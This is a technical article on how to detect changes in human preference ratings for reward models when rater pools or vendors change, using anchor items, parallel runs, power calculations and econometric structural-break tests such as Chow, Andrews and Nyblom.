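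In all three comparisons, the models trained on the stricter group's ratings scored better. Stricter ratings may have taught the models to avoid more kinds of response. GPT-4o-mini's standard may also be closer to that of the stricter groups, much as most of the models Occhipinti and colleagues tested matched White annotators best. GPT-4o-mini agreed with human experts 85% of the time, which does not rule out such a bias.

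The way the researchers combined the ratings affected toxicity more than the raters' gender did. Training on majority verdicts instead of all individual ratings reduced the improvement in toxicity by 0.084, more than twice the gender difference. A company that changes its vendor and its way of combining ratings in the same month could easily attribute the effect of the new method to the new raters.

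The study is only indirect evidence about reward models because it used direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on preferences without building a separate reward model.

### Preferences stated in the prompt

In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested whether reward models can adjust when different users want different things. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four responses that differed in qualities such as formality, length and technical detail, and a prompt to suit each response. The prompts for a task about armed robbery included requests for a precise legal definition and for an explanation to teenagers at a safety workshop.

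The best of 24 reward models picked the intended response in 69.97% of pairs. This is close to the 69.6% in the InstructGPT test, but it is worse because every prompt here was written to have one right answer, so the ceiling should be near 100%. When the models had to pick the best of all four responses, the highest score was 49.27%, compared with 25% for guessing. The best pairwise model did better on chat (73.1%) and safety (73.2%) than on writing (67.7%) and reasoning (65.9%).

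A change of raters is harder to handle in one respect, because the prompt contains no sign that different people are now judging. But real groups may differ less than these deliberately contrasting styles. RMGAP has no human raters, so it can't show how much a particular change of pool would reduce accuracy.

### How an average can hide a break

Different groups of raters often share simple preferences about style and format. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* found that between five and ten concepts, such as a multi-paragraph response with headers, accounted for much of the preference signal in each of six datasets. A reward model that has learned such preferences from one pool will still predict many of another pool's choices correctly, even if it fails on topics where the two pools disagree.

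In the invented example below, the new raters agree with each other slightly more on everyday requests but have different views on contested topics. The 10% share for contested topics follows Saakyan and colleagues' rough estimate for sensitive items.

| Topic slice | Share of pairs | Accuracy with old raters | Accuracy with new raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests | 90% | 73% | 75% |
| Contested topics | 10% | 73% | 48% |
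| Weighted mean | 100% | 73.0% | 72.3% |

With 1,000 test pairs from each pool, the standard error of the change in the mean is about 2 points, so a fall of 0.7 would look like noise. On the 100 contested pairs, the model's accuracy falls by 25 points to no better than chance, and with a standard error of about 7 points, that fall is easy to detect.

Real data show a similar pattern when the source of the conversations changes. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) asked three people to estimate how ten others would split between two responses. For prompts with one correct answer, the OpenAssistant model's correlation with these estimates was 0.84 on the kinds of data it was trained on and 0.69 on unfamiliar datasets. For prompts with several good answers, it fell from 0.69 to 0.25. The same three people made all the estimates, so a change of raters can't explain the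 drops. The unfamiliar samples were tiny, with only 10 pairs for single-answer prompts and 34 for the others.

An average can also hide changes that cancel out. Figures from Oh and colleagues imply that fine-tuning the OpenAssistant model corrected its errors on about 11 pairs in every 100 and introduced errors on about 8, while average accuracy rose by less than 4 points. When they fine-tuned only on pairs where a country's raters had disagreed with the original model, accuracy on that country's full test set fell to 46.9%. That training data left out the preferences the raters shared with the original model.

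However, raters do not always agree on style. Movva and colleagues found in *What's in My Human Feedback?* that Reddit users favoured jokes and informality, while raters in PRISM and another dataset disliked them. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) classed 39% of the pairs in the MultiPref dataset as contested. In a sample they examined by hand, response length contributed to 38% of the disagreements. A team that checks only political or safety topics could therefore miss disagreement over how long answers should be.

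The reward model's margin does little to identify contested pairs. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that standard reward models gave contested pairs margins similar to those of pairs on which raters agreed, even when trained on every rater's label instead of the majority verdict.

Two pools of raters can also rank whole systems identically while disagreeing on individual comparisons. MultiPref contains ratings from crowdworkers and screened experts, and Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, compared them on 2,885 pairs where each pool was unanimous. The pools chose opposite winners in 9.2% of these pairs but ranked the six language models in the same order. Jha estimates that with ten models, there would be an 86% chance of at least one changing places. The disagreement was about as common between closely matched models as between models far apart in quality, so checking only closely matched models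 would not find most of it.

### The missing experiment

Hardly any published study follows one reward model through a real change of raters. The InstructGPT test split a single team of raters, and the PRISM comparison changed the conversations along with the people. A cleaner experiment would have two pools label the same pairs, train one reward model on each pool's labels, and test both models on new labels from the second pool. The maximum achievable accuracy would be the same for both models, so the difference in their accuracy would measure how much is lost by training on the first pool's labels instead of the second's.

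MultiPref could be used to test whether a reward model trained on one pool of raters fits another, since two crowdworkers and two experts rated each of its 10,461 pairs. Jha expects the choice of pool to affect reward models but tested only LLM judges. All three judges agreed more with the crowdworkers than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. The cause of this gap is unknown, and it was not significant for one judge in an earlier run with half as many pairs.

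The Community Alignment dataset, which Zhang and colleagues published alongside their five-country survey, has at least ten raters for each of 2,582 prompts. Where those raters come from different groups, researchers could use the overlap to test how well a reward model trained on one group predicts another's choices. PRISM is unsuitable for this test because only one participant rated each conversation.

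## Collecting ratings so that a break can be seen

A developer can easily compare two rater pools if both have rated the same outputs and the records show who gave each rating. Few datasets meet both conditions without planning, and developers usually can't fix the others after the old vendor's raters have left.

### What to store with each rating

Each rating needs a rater ID, vendor, project, date and time, and the version of the instructions and rating screen. The rater IDs let an analyst tell whether an average rating changed because the same raters began rating differently or because different raters replaced them.

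Rewording the instructions can change ratings even when the meaning stays the same. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) had ten freelancers rate 650 items under paraphrased instructions, and estimates that rewording lowers human agreement by about 0.07 in kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance. An earlier study it cites found a fall from 0.81 to 0.72, although the annotators had confirmed that the task was the same. TIMSS (2024), an international school test of maths and science, requires scoring guides to stay the same for any question it reuses to measure trends. A team changing vendors should likewise keep its instructions the same until it has finished comparing the two pools of raters.

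Demographic records need the raters' consent. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that OpenAI asked its labellers about gender, ethnicity, nationality, age and education, and told them that their answers would not affect hiring or firing. The survey was anonymous, which protected the 21 people who answered but meant that nobody could link their answers to their ratings. A team could instead ask permission to store the answers under each rater's ID, let people skip any question, and keep the file away from whoever assigns the work.

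### Repeating a fixed comparison

An anchor item is an output, or a pair of outputs, that raters judge again at intervals. The item stays the same, so a lasting change in its ratings must come from the raters or their working conditions.

OpenAI's summarisation researchers used a version of this in 2020 because they worried about "labeler drift" as new labellers joined and existing ones gained experience. Most batches included comparisons between summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts and summaries by a baseline model trained only to imitate human-written examples. The researchers tracked how often labellers preferred one source to the other and reported, without giving numbers, that this rate stayed fairly constant, within noise.

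This check could have missed a lot because it used some of the easiest comparisons in the project. The best labellers agreed with the researchers on about 85% of them. On the hardest pairs, which came from a single trained model, the weakest labellers agreed with the researchers about 65% of the time. A change in taste could alter many verdicts on close pairs but hardly any on easy ones. The baseline also went through four versions during the project, so the comparison itself may have changed. Even if labellers prefer the human summary 60% of the time in both March and June, they may still have changed their verdicts on many individual pairs. Storing the exact pairs and having people rate them again would reveal those changes.

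### One anchor item is not enough

Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate six AI-generated research ideas and one human-written idea from their own field. The researchers rated the same human-written idea again a median of 23 days later, along with a new selection of AI ideas. They didn't know that an idea would be repeated.

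The repeated idea's average score rose by 0.44 points on a ten-point scale (95% confidence interval −0.12 to 1.01), so the true change could have been zero or a full point. Whether the rise was statistically significant depended on how the analysis treated outliers. One person's score would have had to change by about 4.4 points to be distinguishable from ordinary inconsistency. Averaging over 63 people lowers that threshold to just under 0.6 points, which is still more than the observed rise.

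By the same figures, a study of about 200 people who each rated one idea twice would have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise of 0.44. Having the 63 researchers repeat four ideas each would work about as well if their errors on different ideas were independent. Zhang, Wang and Chen also recommend repeating more items, but they had wanted to avoid lengthening their survey, which took 20 to 30 minutes.

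Their main conclusion also depends on this anchor. Between the two rounds, they tuned an AI evaluator to the first ratings and used it to choose the second set of AI ideas, which scored 0.29 points higher than the first. When they subtracted each person's change on the repeated idea, the gain became −0.16, and they concluded that it had vanished. But the interval for the corrected figure runs from −0.77 to 0.45, which includes the original 0.29, so the study can't distinguish a real gain from drift. Subtracting a noisy anchor adds its noise to the result, so a team with only one or two anchor items may be better off reporting the uncertainty than correcting for drift.

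### Trend scoring in educational testing

Testing agencies use many more anchors. When an exam reuses a written question, the agency can use trend scoring, in which the new scorers mark a sample of old papers mixed in with the new ones.

Liao, Wang and Cao (2019), in *Equating a Mixed-Format Test With and Without Constructed-Response Anchor Items*, examined how a change of scorers affected results on a US licensing test for teachers, using just over 500 old papers for each of two versions. The new scorers' marks lowered the average total by 0.84 points on one version and raised it by 0.72 on the other. These shifts are small compared with the standard deviation of about 10, but written answers counted for only 30% of the total, and the programme regards an error of more than half a point as large. Without the old papers, the programme would have mistaken the change in marking for a change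 in the candidates.

The shift also varied with the quality of the paper. On one version the new scorers were harsher on papers of average quality, and on the other they were more lenient on weak ones. Adding a constant to every score wouldn't correct either shift, so anchors should cover the whole range of quality. Marking each old paper once gave results within about 0.3 points of marking it twice. This suggests that a developer with a fixed number of ratings should rerate more outputs once rather than fewer outputs twice.

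The way a team picks its old items can make ratings seem to have drifted when they haven't. Suppose that 80% of outputs are acceptable and that every rater, old or new, misjudges 10% of them. The old raters then accept 74%. To get a balanced set, the team picks 100 outputs that the old raters accepted and 100 that they rejected. Almost a third of the rejected outputs were in fact acceptable, and the new raters accept many of these. They accept 61% of the whole set, compared with 50% for the old raters, so they look 11 points more lenient even though they judge in the same way.

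Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, found in simulations that rescoring a set of old items balanced across the original scores grossly inflates false alarms in the usual paired test. Drawing old items in proportion to how often each score was originally given avoids the problem. Another solution is to compare the new scores with second scores from the first occasion, separately for each original score. This kept false alarms to about 2% on average however the items were chosen, but it works only if the team had some items rated twice before the switch. Preference data can have the same problem. If a team chooses pairs because the old raters were unanimous about them, agreement will probably fall under any new raters.

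### How often people contradict themselves

Old and new ratings would disagree somewhat even if nothing had changed. NAEP, the US national school assessment, allows for this by comparing agreement across years with agreement between scorers in the previous assessment. The two should be within 8 percent of each other for questions with two or three score levels, and within 10 percent for those with four to six. To measure agreement between scorers, NAEP has a second scorer mark 5 percent of responses in large state samples and 25 percent in smaller national ones.

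School tests have the advantage of detailed marking guides. When scorers re-marked old fourth-grade maths answers in TIMSS 2019, they matched the original score exactly 97% of the time. *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program*, from Measurement Inc., reports that years of drift moved pupils' final results by less than one point on scales spanning hundreds of points. Measurement Inc. sells scoring services, so it has a commercial interest in that finding.

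People are much less consistent about which chatbot response they prefer. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people rejudged pairs of responses to their own queries after three days. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. The figure was 74% where they had first called one response much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. With so few cases, the overall rate could plausibly be from about 57% to 79%. Some of the other 32% may have been changes to "about the same" rather than reversals.

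Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many ratings don't reflect genuine preferences. In a larger reanalysis, they searched PRISM for people who had scored the same response more than once. One person scored identical replies to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. In the 44 exact repeats they examined, scores differed by an average of 35 points out of 100. But they had selected these cases because the scores differed by at least 15 points, so the 44 can't show how common such differences are.

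Their broader counts don't settle it either. In the main analysis, 20% of 683 similar pairs had a gap of 15 points or more, compared with 55% of about 44,000 in a robustness check at the same similarity threshold. The larger set probably includes different responses to the same prompt, which a consistent person could reasonably score differently.

Ghafouri and colleagues compared three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent in meaning from PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings by 100 people. About 17% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points between the two wordings. This figure probably overstates random inconsistency, because raters as a group saw a difference within at least one pair. For a request about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, the average score was 80 with one wording and 65 with the other.

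Raters are more consistent on other tasks. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports high consistency when people rated the similarity of two responses again after a long delay and in reverse order. Because consistency varies by task, a team has to measure it on its own task. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat, and collecting 15 to 20 repeats per person. That is enough to estimate a pool's consistency but not an individual's. With 20 repeats and a true rate of 68%, one person's measured consistency could easily be 20 points too high or too low.

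If the same people are still rating, the right baseline is how consistent they are with themselves. If others have replaced them, the baseline should be how often two people from the old pool agreed. Suppose two old raters agreed 73% of the time, and new raters match old verdicts 67% of the time. If each figure comes from 75 pairs, the margin of error on the difference is about 15 points, so the six-point gap could easily be chance. With 1,500 pairs behind each figure, the margin is just over 3 points, and the gap is hard to dismiss as chance.

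### How many comparisons a team needs

Take a pool whose choices agree with the target on 73% of comparisons, and suppose that a change of raters lowers this to 68%. The number of comparisons needed in each period is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two agreement rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size. With 0.73 and 0.68, the answer is about 1,300 in each period. This assumes independent comparisons, and many ratings from the same person count for less.

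Anchor items reduce the number. If two raters make different choices on the same pair, exactly one of them agrees with the target. Agreement therefore falls by the share of pairs that went from right to wrong, minus the share that went from wrong to right. Pairs on which the verdict stayed the same add no noise. If $D$ is the share of verdicts that changed and $d$ is the fall in agreement, the number of anchor pairs is roughly

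$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\, D}{d^2}$$

In OpenAI's summarisation project, two labellers disagreed on about 27% of comparisons. With $D = 0.27$, a five-point fall means that 16% of verdicts went from right to wrong and 11% from wrong to right. Detecting that fall takes about 850 pairs, or about 1,000 with $D = 0.32$, the rate from the three-day repeat test.

| Agreement falls from 73% to | Different comparisons, per period | Target verdicts for these | Anchor pairs (each needs one target verdict) |
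|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3,550 | 7,100 | 2,350 |
| 68% | 1,300 | 2,600 | 850 |
| 63% | 340 | 680 | 210 |

Using anchor pairs cuts the number of ratings needed by about a third. It cuts the number of target verdicts by about two thirds, because an expert has to judge each anchor pair only once. Expert time usually costs more than ordinary ratings, so the saving in verdicts is the better reason to use anchors.

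### Running both pools at once

Rerating old items after a switch compares the new raters' current judgments with judgments the old raters made months ago. In the meantime, everyone may have become used to better chatbots and started to judge more harshly. A parallel run, with both pools rating during the same weeks, removes this difference in timing. For the same reason, the University of Michigan's parallel web survey helped interpret its consumer index years later.

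The old and new raters should judge the same comparisons, using the same interface and instructions. If the new vendor insists on its own interface, some of the old raters can use it too, which separates the effect of the interface from the effect of the raters. Quality filters should also stay the same. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of annotators gave harm scores 13 points higher than the other half, so a vendor that removes inconsistent raters could raise the average even if it recruits the same people.

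Two pools rating 850 comparisons would supply 1,700 ratings. At 50 cents each, the price Ghafouri and colleagues use in a costing example, the ratings would cost $850, not including the target verdicts.

Some of the old raters can also keep working after the switch. An analyst can then compare them with the new raters on the new work, which connects the batches even where the outputs differ. Two old raters are too few, because if one becomes harsher relative to the other, nobody can tell which of them changed. With ten, one who has changed will usually stand out, especially if the team has a history of each rater's severity.

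OpenAI's summarisation project connected its raters differently, by drawing 10–20% of each labeller's questions from a shared pool. Shared questions also help when the raters change without warning. xAI's annotation team lost a third of its members in an afternoon, too fast for anyone to arrange a parallel run. A team that rerates its anchors every month will at least have recent ratings from the people who left.

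### Measuring the target regularly

Anchor ratings show whether the raters have changed, but detecting a break also requires regular measurements of the target.

In *Play Favorites* (2025), a study of bias in LLM judges, three trained annotators scored every response, and a separate team with more expertise rescored a random 210. Samples of that size before and after a change would reliably reveal a fall from 73% only if it were at least about 13 points. Detecting a five-point fall would take 1,300 target verdicts, which a team could collect in a year at about 110 a month. A team that can't wait that long could save part of its budget for anchor pairs around planned switches.

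The sample of outputs that experts judge has to be random. If they see only outputs that users complained about, they will miss the wrong answers that raters liked. They should also judge without seeing the score, since a high score could influence them.

Experts can drift too, as the Duke researchers may have, so the panel needs a few anchor items of its own. Replacing the panel with an LLM because it is more consistent wouldn't solve this. In *From Citations to Contributions* (2026), two rounds of human scores for sections of 50 research papers had a rank correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.95 for two rounds by Claude Sonnet 4.6. But the paper warns that a model can repeat the same bias every time.

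### How anchor items fail

Raters may recognise an item and repeat their earlier answer, which makes them look more consistent than they are. Familiarity can also change a rating, and Zhang, Wang and Chen could not rule this out as a cause of the rise at Duke. Spacing out the repeats, reversing the order of the two responses and hiding anchors among ordinary work all make recognition less likely. New raters haven't seen the anchors before, so comparing them with veterans who have can produce a difference that wouldn't appear on outputs new to both groups.

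A more serious problem arises when a team trains new raters to match the old answers on the anchor items, because the raters can then score perfectly on the anchors and still judge everything else differently. NAEP uses sets of old responses both to qualify scorers and to monitor their consistency over time. OpenAI trained its labellers on a shared set, with feedback on some of the researchers' choices, and kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. A team should therefore monitor raters with a separate set of anchors, which it keeps out of rater training and the reward model's training data, and away from anyone tuning an LLM judge.

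Attention checks don't replace anchors, because careful raters will pass them whatever their standards are. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity* included pairs of identical responses to test whether annotators would notice, and in one round 15 of 16 judgments gave these pairs the top similarity score.

Anchors can also stop resembling the outputs being evaluated. Two responses from a two-year-old model may differ in obvious ways, such as one being false, while two current responses differ in tone or in how well a long program works. The Duke anchor had this problem from the start, because its human-written ideas came from published papers and scored well above the AI-generated ones. If raters had become stricter about only the AI ideas, the anchor's scores would not have changed.

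Replacing the whole set at once would solve this but lose the connection with earlier ratings. A team can instead retire a quarter of its anchors at a time and have the same raters judge the old and new anchors together before each switch. Each switch adds some error. If every switch adds a standard error of 1 point and the errors are independent, the standard error after four switches is 2 points. Liao and colleagues warn that small shifts in the same direction can add up to a substantial change in the standard, so some of the original anchors should stay in use as long as raters can judge them sensibly.

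## Testing past data for a break

Suppose a company switched labelling vendors last year and kept 2,000 comparisons from each side of the switch. In each comparison, one rater scored two responses, A and B, and an expert panel later decided which was better. The company wants to know whether the raters' scores tracked the panel's verdicts as well after the switch as before. Because a verdict is a choice between two responses, the equation for a break becomes a logistic regression:

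$$P(\text{panel prefers } A) = \sigma(a + b \times \text{margin})$$

The margin is the rater's score for A minus the score for B. The company divides the margins in each period by their standard deviation, so $b$ doesn't fall just because the new raters use more of the scale. This assumes the outputs vary in quality about as much in both periods.

If A and B are in random order, $a$ should be close to zero. If A is always the newer model's response, $a$ measures how much more often the panel prefers the newer model than the margins predict.

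In this example, $b$ is 1.00 before the switch and 0.78 after it, each with a standard error of 0.06. When a rater scored A one standard deviation above B, the panel agreed 73% of the time before the switch and 69% after. When the margin was two standard deviations, agreement fell from 88% to 83%.

The same regression works for a reward model or an LLM judge, as long as the margins come from the version in use at the time. You can't detect a change of raters from the margins of a single frozen reward model.

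### A date fixed in advance

The standard test for a break at a known date comes from the economist Gregory Chow. Chow (1960), in *Tests of Equality Between Sets of Coefficients in Two Linear Regressions*, asked whether a batch of additional observations belongs to the same regression as the earlier ones. An analyst fits one line to all the data, then a separate line to each period, and checks whether the separate lines fit better than chance would explain. For an ordinary regression with $k$ coefficients and $n$ observations, the statistic is

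$$F = \frac{(SSE_{\text{one line}} - SSE_{\text{two lines}})/k}{SSE_{\text{two lines}}/(n-2k)}$$

where $SSE$ is the sum of squared errors. Hansen (1992) traces the idea to Ronald Fisher's work of 1922 and credits Chow with apparently being the first to use it to test stability over time.

A logistic regression has no squared errors to compare, so the analyst compares log-likelihoods, which measure how probable the fitted model makes the recorded verdicts. The likelihood-ratio statistic is twice the gain in log-likelihood from fitting the two periods separately. The Wald statistic gives nearly the same answer in large samples and needs only the two estimates and their standard errors:

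$$W = \frac{(1.00-0.78)^2}{0.06^2+0.06^2} \approx 6.7$$

If $b$ had not changed, $W$ would exceed 3.84 5% of the time and 6.7 about 1% of the time, so the company would conclude that $b$ fell. Testing $a$ and $b$ together raises the 5% threshold to 5.99, because two coefficients are more likely than one to differ by chance.

### Searching for the date

Chow's test requires a break date chosen without looking at the results. Hansen gives the 1974 oil shock as an example. Economists link it to a slowdown in output because they saw output slow afterwards, so the same figures can't provide a conventional test of that link. A company has the same problem if it sees poor results for March on a dashboard, finds in its log that new instructions came out that month, and then uses the 3.84 threshold.

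In 1960 Richard Quandt proposed calculating the statistic for every possible date and taking the largest. Few people used the method at first, because nobody knew how large the maximum would be in stable data. Ordinary testing theory doesn't apply, because the date of the change has no meaning if nothing has changed. In *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change With Unknown Change Point*, Andrews (1993) worked out the distribution of the maximum for a wide class of models, including logistic regression.

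The threshold has to be higher because a search has many chances to find an unusual split. An analyst who searched the middle 70% of stable data and still used 3.84 would report a break about one time in three. Neighbouring dates split the data in almost the same way, so their statistics are similar, and the threshold rises far less than it would for thousands of independent tests. The correct 5% threshold is 8.68, roughly what 16 independent tests would require. Andrews (2003), a correction to *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, gives this figure and also fixes an error in the original table for tests of eight coefficients.

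Suppose that 6.7 is the largest value at any date in the example. It falls short of 8.68, and even of the 10% threshold of 7.12. Whether the company can report a break therefore depends on what it had settled before looking at the results:

| Fixed before looking at the results | 5% threshold | Does 6.7 pass? |
|---|---|---|
| The exact date | 3.84 | Yes |
| A range covering the middle 20% of the data | 6.40 | Yes |
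| A list of five logged events | 6.63 | Barely |
| Only that the break is in the middle 70% | 8.68 | No |
| Only that the break is in the middle 90% | 9.71 | No |

The threshold for five events divides the 5% false-alarm rate equally among them. The other thresholds assume a test of $b$ alone. Searching the middle 70% for a change in either $a$ or $b$ raises the threshold to 11.72.

The date with the largest statistic is also the natural estimate of when the break happened, but it can be very imprecise. Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, a set of lecture slides, gives a formula by the econometrician Jushan Bai for a confidence interval around the date. For a break near the middle of the data, the 95% interval extends in each direction by roughly

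$$\frac{11}{4W}$$

of the whole dataset. With $W = 6.7$ that is 41%, or about 1,600 of the 4,000 comparisons on either side. $W$ would have to reach 55 to narrow this to 5%. Bai derived the formula for ordinary regression, so it is only a rough guide here, and Casini and Perron (2018), in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, report that such intervals are too narrow when breaks are small. A log entry will usually date a change far better than a statistical search can.

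Tests on small datasets also produce too many false alarms. Hansen searched for a break in a seven-coefficient model of US output between 1960 and 2011 and found a largest statistic of 27, just above the 1% threshold of 26.72. He then simulated outcomes with no break, keeping the explanatory variables fixed. About 11% of the simulations gave a statistic at least as large, so the apparent break was not significant even at the 10% level.

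A team can do the same with preference data. It keeps the real margins and dates, generates new verdicts from the single curve fitted to all the data, and repeats the search at least 1,000 times. This also allows for a change in the spread of the margins, which Andrews's thresholds don't. O'Reilly and Whelan (2005) likewise found in *Testing Parameter Stability* that the standard thresholds performed poorly when the size of the errors varied, and that a simulation method did well.

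### Clustering by rater

The calculation so far treats the 4,000 comparisons as independent. But if each rater supplied 100 of them, only 20 people rated before the switch and 20 after it. Some people's scores track the panel closely and others' hardly at all, so the comparisons from any one rater resemble each other. As with POPQUORN's offensiveness ratings, this makes the estimate less certain than it looks. Its variance grows by a factor called the design effect:

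$$1 + (m-1)\rho = 1 + 99 \times 0.05 \approx 6$$

As before, $m$ is the number of ratings per rater, but $\rho$ is now the correlation between the contributions that one rater's comparisons make to the estimate of $b$. The Wald statistic falls from 6.7 to about 1.1, well below both 3.84 and 8.68. The standard errors rise from 0.06 to about 0.15, and the 95% interval for the fall in $b$ runs from −0.19 to 0.63. The data are now compatible with anything from a slight improvement to the loss of more than half the original slope.

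In this example, even a correlation of 0.05 implies that individual raters' values of $b$ have a standard deviation of about 0.6. Two groups of 20 raters from the same vendor would then typically differ by about 0.2 in average $b$, which is nearly as large as the observed fall.

The corresponding figure for POPQUORN was about 0.24. Much of that came from differences in severity, which largely cancel out of a margin, so $\rho$ should be smaller here, but a team still has to estimate it from its own data.

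The company doesn't always need to cluster. If it only wants to know whether the ratings it already bought from these 40 people tracked the panel less closely after the switch, 6.7 is the right figure. If it wants to judge the new vendor, or predict how well the vendor's next recruits will rate, it should use 1.1.

With only 20 raters in each period, clustered standard errors are unreliable and tend to be too small. An alternative is to assign the 40 raters at random to "before" and "after", recalculate the difference in $b$, and repeat this many times to see how often the difference reaches 0.22. If some people rated in both periods, comparing their later ratings with their earlier ones removes much of the variation between raters.

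Using more raters also helps. If 200 raters on each side had supplied ten comparisons each, the design effect would be 1.45 and the Wald statistic would be 4.6, which exceeds the threshold for a break at a known date.

This problem is harder to see with a reward model, because training combines all the raters' habits into one set of scores. The team can measure that model's $b$ precisely with thousands of test comparisons, but not how much $b$ would vary if 20 other people from the same vendor had supplied the training data. To estimate that, the team would have to retrain the model several times on different samples of raters.

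### More than one break

A test for a single break can miss two breaks that cancel out. Suppose a company uses a temporary vendor for the middle third of the data, and $b$ falls from 1.00 to 0.78 and then returns to 1.00. The best single split has 1.00 on one side and an average of 0.89 on the other, which gives a Wald statistic of about 1.5, even if the comparisons are independent. Testing the middle third against the rest gives about 6.

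Searching for several break dates at once used to require too much computation. Two years of weekly data have 103 possible break dates, and there are about 88 million ways to choose five of them. But each combination divides the data into segments, or runs of consecutive weeks, and there are only 5,460 possible segments. The algorithm in Bai and Perron (2003), *Computation and analysis of multiple structural change models*, calculates how well the model fits each segment, then uses those results to find the best combination without trying every one.

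The number of breaks is usually unknown too. Casini and Perron recommend starting with a "double maximum" test, which compares no breaks with any number up to a limit, usually five. In simulations it detected breaks almost as well as a test that was given the right number. If it finds a break, the analyst can test whether each additional break improves the fit enough to keep it. Starting with a test for one break and stopping at the first test that finds nothing is riskier, because the first test would probably miss the temporary vendor in the example.

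Statisticians have also developed break tests for the Bradley-Terry model. *Detecting Abrupt Changes in Sequential Pairwise Comparison Data* (Li, Wang and Rinaldo, 2022) presents a method for finding when the scores of the compared items changed. The method divides the data into periods, fits separate scores to each, and adds a penalty for every extra period. When every pair of items is equally likely to be compared, doubling the number of items roughly quadruples the number of comparisons needed between breaks to detect breaks of a given size.

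In *Change Point Detection in Pairwise Comparison Data with Covariates*, Han and Lee (2024) let the scores depend partly on measured features of the items. They applied the method to basketball results and found changes that matched known events in the teams' history. For chatbot responses, the features could include length or the use of headers, so the method could detect when raters began to reward longer answers.

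Both methods work without target verdicts, so they are cheaper to run on large archives of ratings. Without those verdicts, however, they can detect a change in preferences but not a break.

### Few ratings after the switch

Searching the middle 70% of the data leaves out the first and last 600 of the 4,000 comparisons. A company that switched vendors last week is most interested in the final few. Chow's paper covered the case of a small new batch, but his test assumes normally distributed errors. Andrews published an alternative in 2003 that compares the newest batch with earlier batches of the same size. Hansen sets out the procedure for ordinary regression, and a version for preference data would work like this:

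1. Fit one curve to all the data. For each comparison, subtract the predicted probability that the panel prefers A from the actual verdict (1 for A, 0 for B).
2. In the newest batch, multiply each of these errors by its margin, add up the products and square the total. Divide by the sum of the squared margins.
3. Calculate the same statistic for every earlier batch, each time refitting the curve without half of that batch.
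4. Count the share of earlier batches whose statistic is at least as large as the newest one's. This share is the p-value.

If only one of 40 earlier weeks gives a statistic as large as last week's, the p-value is 0.025. This comparison allows for ordinary week-to-week variation, including variation from raters joining and leaving. But if the same 20 people rated in all 40 weeks, those weeks can't show how much results vary between groups of raters.

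A longer history makes the p-value more precise but can't compensate for a small new batch. *Testing for Structural Stability in the Whole Sample* notes that tests of this kind are not consistent, meaning that they can miss a real break however much earlier data there is. With 200 comparisons after the switch, the standard error of the new $b$ is about 0.19. A 5% test would then detect a fall from 1.00 to 0.78 only about one time in five, even if the comparisons are independent. For an 80% chance of detection, $b$ would have to fall to about 0.44.

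### Gradual drift

When a product's audience changes over two years, there may be no break date to find. Jukka Nyblom's test looks for any lasting movement in a coefficient, including a slow slide. Hansen describes how it works. The analyst fits a single curve to all the data and calculates

$$f_t = \text{margin}_t \times (\text{verdict}_t - \text{predicted probability}_t)$$

for each comparison in order of date. If $b$ has been falling, the single curve is too flat for the early data and too steep for the later data, so the early values of $f_t$ tend to be positive and the later ones negative. Their running total $S_t$ climbs, then returns to zero. If $b$ is stable, the total wanders around zero. The test statistic measures how far it strays:

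$$L = \frac{\sum S_t^2}{n \sum f_t^2}$$

The 5% threshold is 0.470 for one coefficient and 0.749 for two.

The vendor example would typically give an $L$ of about 0.6 if the comparisons were independent. That is significant at the 5% level, although the search over dates found no significant break in the same data. Nyblom's test is relatively sensitive to breaks near the middle of the data because the running total can build up on both sides. A company that runs both tests and reports whichever is significant will have a false alarm rate above 5%, so it should choose one test in advance. A design effect of 6 from clustering would reduce $L$ to about 0.1.

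A gradual change is harder to detect than a sudden one of the same size. If $b$ fell steadily from 1.00 to 0.78 over the 4,000 comparisons, $L$ would average about 0.4 and usually be below the threshold. Zivot (2003) points out in *Lectures on Structural Change* that a high $L$ also does not show when the coefficient changed or whether it changed suddenly.

### Other reasons for a significant result

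Testing topics separately can reveal a break that the average hides, but with 20 topics and no real change, there is a 64% chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level. Dividing the false-alarm rate by 20 raises the threshold for each topic's test statistic from 3.84 to 9.14. A fall in accuracy from 73% to 48% on 100 pairs per period gives a statistic of about 14, which still exceeds the higher threshold. A ten-point fall on the same number of pairs gives only 2.3, which is below even the single-test threshold of 3.84, so very small slices are of little use.

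Hansen tested forecasts of US output at eight horizons for instability in the last three years of data. One of the eight p-values was 0.02, but a weighted version of the same test gave 0.29 at that horizon. He concluded that the evidence did not suggest instability. A team that considered only the 0.02 would have reached the opposite conclusion.

A change in the mix of prompts can also shift $b$. Suppose $b$ is 1.2 for factual questions and 0.5 for long programs, both before and after the switch. If factual questions fall from 70% of the data to 40%, the overall $b$ falls from about 0.99 to about 0.78, although raters judge each kind of task as well as before. The team can estimate a separate $b$ for each kind of prompt and test whether those changed, if both periods contain enough of each kind. If the new vendor took over on the day the product started handling code, no regression can separate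 the two changes, but having both pools rate the same anchor pairs could.

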